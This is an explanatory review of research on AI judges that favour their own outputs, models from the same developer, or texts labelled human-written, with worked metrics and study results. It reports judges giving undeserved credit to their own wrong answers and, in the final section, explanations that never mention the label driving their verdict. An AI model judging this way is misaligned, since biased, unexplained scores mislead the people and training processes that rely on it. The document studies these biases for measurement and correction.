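# How AI evaluators are swayed by who produced an output

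## AI judges and the ways a producer can show through

An AI judge is a language model that scores a piece of work or chooses between two pieces. The producer is whoever made the work, usually another language model but sometimes the judge itself or a person. The judge's verdict can depend on the producer, though ideally it would depend only on the work. Judges now rank models, steer their training and screen people's writing, so researchers have spent several years measuring this dependence and looking for its causes.

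AI judges spread because human raters are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii, have no single right answer that a program could check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chat assistants' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Such percentages overstate how well a judge matches human raters, because two raters who guess will also agree fairly often. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

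### Formats and uses

Judges work in three main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. This brings out small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one answer and rates it on a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt that has the judge give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Scoring takes fewer judgments when there are many models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss fine differences and that scores may shift when the judge model changes.

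In the third format, the judge uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met, instead of giving an overall impression. A criterion can be as easy to check as "no commas" or as open to interpretation as the tone of a doctor's advice. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes rubrics as increasingly popular for both benchmarks and training. HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chat assistants, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 cases. In any of the formats, the prompt can also include a reference answer for comparison.

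AI judges are most visibly used in benchmarks, but they are also used in training, usually as reward models, which score outputs so that the scores can be used to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well. Any bias in the scores can therefore pass into the trained model. A reward model typically returns only a number. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such scorers discriminative judges, to distinguish them from generative judges, which write out a verdict. Developers use both kinds to supply training signals.

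Some systems also use a model to criticise and revise its own drafts, so the judge and producer are the same model by design. Outside AI development, AI judges assess people. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examines judges that mark students' mathematical solutions against a rubric and a reference answer, with partial credit for incomplete reasoning. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines self-preference in recruitment.

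### The standard a fair judge should meet

Write J(t, y, p) for the verdict on a text y that producer p submitted for task t. A fair judge satisfies

J(t, y, p) = J(t, y, q)

for any two producers p and q. If the task and the text stay the same, the verdict stays the same. Job applications give an everyday example. In a well-known field experiment, which *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) recounts, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with African American names. The employers in that experiment were people, but the same test works on a machine: change the name, leave the text alone and see whether the verdict moves.

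The equation has a limit. If nothing outside the text identifies the producer, two identical texts give the judge identical input, and the equation holds automatically, apart from random variation between runs. Different producers seldom write identical texts, however. The more general condition, which Zhou and colleagues formalise, is that the verdict should depend on an answer only through the qualities that matter for the task:

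J = f(Q(t, y))

Here Q(t, y) stands for those qualities, and f turns them into a score or a choice. Tone, formatting and surrounding remarks should not affect the result unless the task calls for them, and wording that only signals who produced the output should not affect it either.

Under this condition, producers can still receive different average scores, since a model that writes better answers should win more often. A wrong verdict can also be an error about quality rather than bias. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the square root of 36 is 7. A judge that accepts it because of weak arithmetic has made such an error. The judge would be biased if its verdict shifted systematically with something irrelevant, such as a confident tone or a famous name. The distinction is important for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other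 producers, because a model that cannot solve a problem may endorse its own wrong solution through either error or bias.

### Three routes from the producer to the verdict

The most direct way to reveal the producer is a source label, a statement in the judge's prompt about who produced the output. It can be as short as a model's name in place of "Assistant A". An experimenter can make the label true or false without changing the output. For instance, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran the same comparisons with correct and swapped labels in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Judging without a source label is called blind evaluation.

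Even in a blind evaluation, the wording of an output can hint at who produced it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) print two replies to a user who asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it was a language model and could not see the user's surroundings, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 named blue jeans right away. Developers can also watermark generated text with a statistical pattern that a holder of the key can detect. A judge might use such traces to identify the producer, an ability called self-recognition when the producer is the judge itself. It might also score familiar wording higher without identifying the producer.

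The last route is shared training. Two models from one developer may have the same base model or much of the same training data, and a smaller model may have learned from text that the judge wrote. The judge then scores by standards that the producer has learned to meet. Favouring models from the same developer or base model is called family bias, and favouring a model trained on data from the judge or a related model is called preference leakage. This route overlaps with the route through wording, since a model trained on the judge's text will tend to write like the judge.

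### Perplexity: how familiar a text looks to a model

Researchers who want to put a number on familiarity usually turn to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. A language model reads a text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability in light of what came before. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

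perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose each word in the phrase "the results show" is one token, and a model assigns the words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the last word were instead "betray", with a probability of only 1/512, the product would fall to 1/4,096 and the perplexity would quadruple to 16.

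Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so another model could assign "betray" a fairly high probability. Wataoka and colleagues found that the models they could measure tend to have lower perplexity on their own outputs, as expected, since models write by picking words to which they assign high probability. But low perplexity does not identify an author, because a stock phrase has low perplexity for almost every model, whoever wrote it.

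### Position bias and why experiments swap the order

In pairwise judging, position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because it appears first or second, can be mistaken for favouritism. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and showing each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. Its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the two assistants, because it had also been favouring the name "Assistant A".

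Swapping the order of two texts exposes position bias without an answer key. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that reversing the texts cannot change which is better. A judge that changes its preference when the order is reversed must therefore be wrong at least once. Repeating the same prompt can miss this bias. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but still heavily favoured one position.

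The order in which a judge sees two answers can distort measures of self-preference. Suppose a judge gives its own answer a 0.8 probability of being better when that answer comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. An experiment that always put the judge's answer first would yield 0.8. The average over both orders is 0.6, which is much closer to an even split, and some or all of the remaining gap may exist because the judge's answer is better. Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues both average over the two orders. In the Panickssery study, swapping the order reversed the preferences of GPT-4 in 25% of cases, of GPT-3.5 in 58% and of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in 89%. Zheng and colleagues adopted a stricter rule, counting a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and treating everything else as a tie.

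Newer language models show much less position bias than older judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, counted the verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The excess was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, against 37 and 21 for two older judges. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. All eight showed position bias, with an excess of up to 24 verdicts in 100, even though they were instructed in the prompt to ignore the order.

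Order can still sway judges when answers are closely matched. Zarei and colleagues had four judges from 2024 and 2025 compare summaries of 200 science articles, with each summary kept to about a tenth of its article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article could change a preference for the second summary into a preference for the first. The researchers suspect that judges fall back on position when they find little difference in quality, but the pairs that flipped were hardly more alike than the pairs that did not. Either the older models or the closer match between texts could explain why these results differ from those of Lukassen and colleagues. Either way, self-preference studies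 often compare outputs of similar quality, so they still need to test each pair in both orders.

A judge using a rubric doesn't have to choose between two answers, but the order of the score options can still affect its scoring. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to pick score options at particular positions in a rubric's list. Shuffling the options a few times reduced the resulting error for most models.

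### The first reports, in 2023

Zheng and colleagues also gave an early name to the tendency to favour one's own work, "self-enhancement bias", which they borrowed from social psychology. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. The researchers concluded that their data were too limited to establish the bias. They added that a cleaner test would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

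Later that year Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, reported a clearer pattern in a different kind of evaluator, automatic measures such as BARTScore. These measures add up the logarithms of the probabilities that an underlying model assigns to each token of a summary, without prompting the model for a judgment. With equal weights and an average over the length, the score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the summary that the model finds most predictable scores highest. The team ran 20 such evaluators on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. Evaluators tended to give inflated scores to summaries from their own underlying model, especially when they had no human-written summary for comparison and when evaluator and producer matched in size and fine-tuning.

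That result follows fairly directly from how the scores work, and it does not show what happens when a judge reads two answers and argues for one of them. The stronger claim, that such judges favour their own work, gained support over the next two years. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant once it controlled for how good the judge was at judging.

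## Telling favouritism from a correct judgment of quality

An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Choosing them at a high rate is therefore not evidence of bias until researchers have worked out how often they deserved to win. Early studies often skipped this step, so their figures mix favouritism with correct judgments of quality.

### Self-preference rate, accuracy and bias

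To separate the two, researchers need a reference verdict, an independent ruling on which output is better. It can come from an answer key, a test run, human raters or neutral models. Roytburg and colleagues define the self-preference rate, SP, as the average probability that the judge gives to its own output being the better one. Accuracy, Acc, is the share of comparisons in which the reference verdict goes to the judge's output. The bias is the difference:

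Bias = SP − Acc

This figure combines two errors that pull in opposite directions. Let D be the rate at which the judge picks its own output when that output is better, and U the rate at which it picks its own output when that output is worse. U measures undeserved self-preference, which papers also call "harmful" or "illegitimate". Since SP = Acc × D + (1 − Acc) × U, subtracting Acc gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − D)

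The term (1 − Acc) × U is unearned credit, the wins the judge gives itself when its work is worse. The term Acc × (1 − D) is unrecognised merit, the wins it deserved but gave to the other output. A judge can make many errors of both kinds and still have a bias of zero.

Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 60% of cases, and the judge picks it in 90% of those cases and in 50% of the rest. Its self-preference rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, which is 14 percentage points above 60%, so its bias is 14 points. Picking its own answer when it isn't better (unearned credit) adds 20 points (0.4 × 0.5), and rejecting its own answer when it is better (unrecognised merit) subtracts 6 (0.6 × 0.1).

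Even the 20 points of unearned credit may have little to do with authorship. A judge that cannot tell which answer is right will pick wrong answers from any producer, and if it guesses at random, it will pick its own worse answer half the time. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer, keeping the better answer, and asking the judge again. The judge in the example picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time. If it picks the substitute 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference is favouritism. Comparisons in which the judge's own answer is worse make up 40% of the total, so favouritism adds 2 points to the overall self-preference rate.

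### Answers that a program can check

Reference verdicts are most reliable where a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks of MBPP+, where they ran the code against tests. Their 11 judges came from three families of open models (Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2) and ranged in size from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

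Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on all three tasks. Most of these choices were justified. On MATH500, when exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer, compared with 52% for Llama 3.2 3B. Models that were more accurate on a task were also more accurate judges overall, with correlations ranging from 0.71 on MMLU to 0.90 on MBPP+.

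Strong models still showed undeserved self-preference. When Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer and its rival had the right one, it chose its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Across judges, this rate tended to rise with accuracy on both datasets, and more weakly on MBPP+.

The 86% figure is based on little evidence, because a strong model is seldom wrong where a weak rival is right. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues gave each of the seven rivals equal weight in the average. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices, they had 20 items for this model and found a rate of 54%.

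The pattern can also be explained without favouritism. A problem that a strong model gets wrong is usually hard, and the misunderstanding that led to the wrong answer can also lead to the wrong verdict. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning first can help it catch the mistake. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, this cut the rate of undeserved self-preference from 60% to 27%, although Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they added their control.

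### Tasks without an answer key

Most work that people give to AI judges has no answer key, so the reference verdict must come from other models or from people. In *Beyond the Surface*, Zhi-Yuan Chen, Hao Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which came from the families under test. The study used 500 items each from AlpacaEval (everyday requests), TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) and a set of German-to-English translations. It measured bias as the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the panel gives them.

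Qwen2.5-72B, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with those of Llama 3.1 70B. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the panel gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them 50.0%, so without the panel, the two models' ratings would suggest that Qwen2.5-72B mildly favoured its own work.

Bias fell sharply as models got larger. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, it was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more, because the two studies measure different things. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues count all comparisons, and a large model loses less often, so it has fewer chances to give itself an undeserved win. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues count only the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. Guessing also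 inflates the measured bias of small models. If a judge's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, its measured bias is 42 points even though it has no favouritism.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues also looked for causes. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of both models in a pair in the same style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to be a chat assistant, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Wording therefore seems to cause part of the bias. Chat training does not create it, since the base version was far more biased than the chat version when each faced a similar-sized rival (25.6 against 0.2 points in one comparison). The study did not control for guessing, so part of that gap may be due to the chat version judging better.

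A panel of models can itself be wrong. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues checked theirs against human annotators on 100 requests. The win rates were close, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the humans, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the requests. Errors can cancel out in a win rate, but they still matter when a study judges whether each win was deserved.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took their reference from people. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 outputs on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then scored the outputs as judges. A direct comparison of human and machine scores would mistake a lenient judge for a biased one, so the researchers fitted a regression. In simplified form, it is

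judge's score = a + b × human score + g × own

where "own" is 1 for the judge's own outputs and 0 for all others. The constant a absorbs general leniency, b measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and g is the self-preference that remains. If a = 0, b = 0.8 and g = 0.25, an output that humans score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge that wrote it and 0.40 if another model wrote it. The full version has further terms for the quality being scored and for favouritism towards models from the same developer.

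The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings would predict. Claude 3 Sonnet and the older Claude v2 showed almost no such effect, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower than predicted. Claude v2 had appeared to favour itself in the raw averages, so comparing against human ratings again changed the conclusion. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own developers.

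The human scores are a noisy measure of quality, though. The raters' agreement was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, and the researchers attribute the low alpha partly to such lopsided ratings. Because the scores are noisy, a regression can't use them to remove quality differences completely. If GPT-4o's answers are better than the human scores reflect, some of that advantage will show up as self-preference.

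### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only outputs that are about equally good, so that quality cannot explain a consistent preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of a quarter point, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

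Yang and colleagues showed each judge its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders, and counted a self-choice only if the judge picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they showed the judge pairs of equally good answers from other models and counted how often it picked an arbitrarily designated target both times. The bias is the self-choice rate minus this baseline.

The results went in both directions:

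| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other models' answers, and three showed no clear lean. Yang and colleagues describe stronger models as often more biased, but they found no clear correlation between bias and the average quality of a model's answers. They also gave every judge 100 pairs of answers with a large quality gap. The 13 judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time showed larger biases on average, about 13 points regardless of direction, compared with about 8 points for the other seven.

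Part of that difference comes from the counting rule. A judge whose choice depends on the order of the answers will rarely pick the same answer in both orders, so its self-choice rate and its baseline both fall. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both positions in 0.7% of cases, and its baseline was also 0.7%. Its near-zero bias reflects inconsistency, since it also did no better than chance on the pairs with a large quality gap.

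Another weakness of the baseline is that it does not remove a judge's taste for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Since either answer in a pair can serve as the target, the baseline comes to roughly half of the judge's consistent verdicts and cannot go much above 50%. This corrects for inconsistency, but a judge that likes bullet points in anyone's answer, and uses them in its own, will still appear to favour itself.

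The equal-quality pairs are also not exactly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer 0.54 points apart on average, about twice the gap that the researchers allow within a pair. Three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of 1,000 answers by quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification of pairs in 80% of cases. Some supposedly equal pairs must therefore contain a better answer that a good judge could spot. Two of the eight self-favouring models are Gemma models, which share a developer with Gemini, so family bias could have affected their scores.

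### What the control removes

Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to four earlier experiments, including both Chen studies and the news-summary study by Panickssery and colleagues. They covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Where a judge's own answer had lost to a rival's, they looked for substitute answers from other models that had lost to the same rival on the same question. They then showed the judge the substitute and the rival's answer, and subtracted the probability it gave the substitute from the probability it had given its own answer.

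In the control, judges preferred wrong answers substituted from another source about 90% as often, on average, as they preferred their own wrong answers. Their votes were also about as uncertain on the substitutes as on their own answers, which fits the idea that difficulty causes most of these errors.

The control also changes how bias relates to model size. The table shows Qwen2.5 models judging AlpacaEval answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, in cases where the neutral panel preferred Llama's answer. The rate for substitutes was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

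| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Picks its own worse answer | Picks a substitute's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model effectively chooses at random. The largest makes far fewer mistakes, but it picks the worse answer about twice as often when that answer is its own as when it is someone else's. The uncontrolled rate would rank the smallest model as the most biased and the largest as the least, while the controlled difference ranks the largest as the most biased.

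Favouritism also remained on MMLU, where seven of the 11 judges still chose their own wrong answers significantly more often than the substitutes. The differences were 17 points for Qwen2.5-32B, 19 for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. On MATH500, only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B kept a significant difference, on 24 and 20 items, while seven of the 11 judges fell to zero or below. (The paper's text counts five, but its table of results has seven.)

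Roytburg and colleagues describe their headline figure, 89.6%, in three ways. In the body of the paper, it is the average share of measured self-preference that judges' uncertainty accounts for, and the remaining 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract applies it to the results that stay significant. The lay summary on the conference website describes it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference. The results table supports the version in the body. Each of its 54 rows covers one judge on one dataset, and the average reduction across the 50 rows that don't cover news summaries is 89.6%.

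This is an average of percentages, and some reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the substitute. Those rows offset others in which much of the self-preference remains, such as Qwen2.5-32B on AlpacaEval, which kept more than half of its original rate. It is also unclear whether the 51% that stay significant are examples or experiments. The abstract refers to "examples", while the body reports that 50% of experiments lose significance. In the table, 28 of the 54 rows (52%) remain significant, and 21 are at or below zero.

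### Are the substitutes equally bad?

The control works only if the substitute is about as bad as the answer it replaces. Roytburg and colleagues know that both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. The control will hide favouritism if the substitutes are better than the answers they replace, and exaggerate it if they are worse.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen their own worse news summaries about half the time. With the control, their results fell to between 18 and 23 points below zero, which means that they chose the substitutes' losing summaries considerably more often than their own. This would reverse the best-known early case of self-preference, but the substitutes for GPT-4 were newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and their losing summaries may simply have been better than GPT-4's. The result casts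 doubt on the original finding, but it is weak evidence that the two GPT models undervalue their own work.

As checks on the other datasets, the researchers found that judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates (correlation about 0.85) and that leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family changed the results little. On the three datasets with checkable answers, they also tried stricter matching. One version kept only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and another kept only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. In both versions, the average difference for Qwen2.5-72B was about 8 points, down from 13 with all substitutes. The averages for four of the 11 judges changed sign between versions, all within 7 points of zero, so the control is more reliable for large effects than for small ones.

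Using a substitute that gives the same wrong answer as the judge is particularly useful on multiple-choice questions. A judge that wrongly judges option B to be correct will favour any answer that argues for B, including its own. If the substitute argues for C, the judge's preference for B will look like a preference for its own output. Qwen2.5-32B kept an average difference of 12 points even when the substitutes shared its wrong answer, so a shared mistake cannot fully explain its results. It may still prefer its own way of arguing for that answer, and Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a preference for certain styles of persuasion could explain the MMLU results.

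### Are the reference verdicts neutral?

The result from an answer key or a test run doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, but a panel of models may have its own preferences. For AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and the translations, Roytburg and colleagues reused the panel from Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues. Its members agreed with one another moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.60 and 0.68. However, models that agree with one another may still disagree with people, and a human might have sided with the judge in some of the cases that the panel marked as undeserved.

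For the news summaries, GPT-5 alone gave the reference verdicts, and the judges were older models from the same developer. If GPT-5 shares some of their preferences, a GPT-4 summary that it still rejected must have been unusually poor. That would make the substitutes look better by comparison and push the result further below zero. Human verdicts on the same pairs would help settle this, and Roytburg and colleagues recommend them for future work.

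### Why two careful studies seem to disagree

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most measured self-preference to difficult questions, while Yang and colleagues found a significant bias in 17 of 20 models. These findings are compatible because the control used by Roytburg and colleagues produces its 90% reduction in raw rates of undeserved self-preference, whereas Yang and colleagues report bias relative to a baseline that already removes guessing. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer in both orders a quarter of the time and picks the target in a baseline pair equally often, so its measured bias is zero. The right comparison is therefore between the biases that Yang and colleagues report and the self-preference that remains after Roytburg and colleagues apply their control. These are similar in size, at roughly 10 to 30 points for the strongest self-favouring judges in the one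 study and 10 to 23 in the other.

The studies also differ in the cases they give the judge. A slight preference for its own answer is enough to decide the verdict when two answers are equally good, but that preference has to outweigh the difference in quality when the judge's own answer is clearly worse. Equal-quality pairs should therefore reveal weak preferences that comparisons with a clear winner would miss.

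A model's measured bias can change direction between tasks and between studies. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU but showed no favouritism on MATH500. On AlpacaEval requests, Yang and colleagues found that it favoured other models' answers by 15 points. Llama 3.1 8B favoured itself by 7 points on AlpacaEval in one study and other models by 6 points in the other. The counting method may explain that reversal, because this model picked its own answer in both orders only 2% of the time, and Roytburg and colleagues instead average its probabilities over the two orders. A judge's bias score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the rival models and the counting method.

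## Labels that say who produced the work

Most judges in the comparisons so far saw no names. To measure what a name does, researchers use a label swap, which works like the experiment with identical résumés: only the source label changes. If J(t, y, s) is the verdict on text y for task t under source label s, then for two labels a and b

label effect = J(t, y, a) − J(t, y, b)

A label swap changes only the label on a text, so the text's quality cancels out when the verdicts are compared. Researchers don't need a reference verdict, which removes the main difficulty in measuring self-preference.

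In a pairwise comparison, researchers usually swap both labels at once. Suppose a judge picks the first story in 62 of 100 pairs when it is labelled machine-written and the second human-written, and in 78 when the labels are swapped. The label effect is 16 percentage points. The stories stay in the same positions, so a constant position bias cancels out. Adding a blind condition shows whether the human label helps a story or the machine label hurts it.

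Swapping the label on a work measures only the effect of the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that many label-swap studies of human evaluators use only human-made items, so they cannot estimate the effect of who or what actually made the work. Several of the studies below vary the label and the actual producer independently.

### Human labels against AI labels

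The largest effects come from a study of literary style. The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw true human and AI labels, and some saw those labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

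| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |

The shift is the difference between the two labelled conditions. Among the models, GPT-4's version lost about 20 points under true labels and gained about 15 under reversed labels, compared with blind evaluation. All 13 models favoured the human label, each more strongly than people did on average.

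The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so the models might have been responding to a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". Both versions produced shifts of similar size. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged every model's version against Queneau's. The shift was 25.8 points, and reversing the labels changed which text the model chose in about a third of 5,846 paired verdicts.

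The label affected choices even in an exercise with a rule that anyone can check. The exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs under true labels and in 23 of 36 when it carried the human label. People chose it less often when it carried the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31 under true labels. The samples are small, but the models' shift is large.

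The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. For the Cockney exercise, Wright respelled words to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang. The models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs under true labels and in 35 of 39 with the labels reversed. Under true labels, one model praised Wright's "extensive phonetic representation", but with the labels reversed, another called Wright's version "nearly incomprehensible".

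To see how common such reversals were, Haverals and Martin had three language models code the reasons judges gave in the second study. When a judge appealed to rule-following under both labellings, its argument switched to favouring the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. For every type of argument, at least 85% of the switches favoured whichever text had the human label. The judges wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons may not show how they reached their verdicts.

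### Experts, humans, AI and unknown sources

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) found a finer ranking in *The Silent Judge*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from the creative-writing benchmark LitBench. People wrote all the texts, but the labels attributed them to a human, a language model or an unknown source, and in one set of tests to a human expert.

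| Judge and task | Human over AI | Human over unknown | AI over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 4 points | 7 points | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 6 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| GPT-4o, stories | 16 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 22 points | 6 points | 5 points |

The resulting order, from most to least favoured, is expert, human, AI, unknown. The lower ranks have consistent support, although a 4-point shift in 100 pairs is a net change of only four verdicts. The top rank rests on one test, in which GPT-4o favoured "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points on the explanations. The researchers did not compare "expert" directly with "human". They report net shifts, so verdicts that moved against the trend cancel out some that followed it.

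The source label never appeared in either judge's explanations of its choices. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) followed up with six judges. On stories, the human label's advantage over the AI label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 points for Gemma 3 27B. Yet on average, source labels appeared in no more than 2% of the judges' explanations, so anyone who checked for this bias by reading them would miss nearly all of it.

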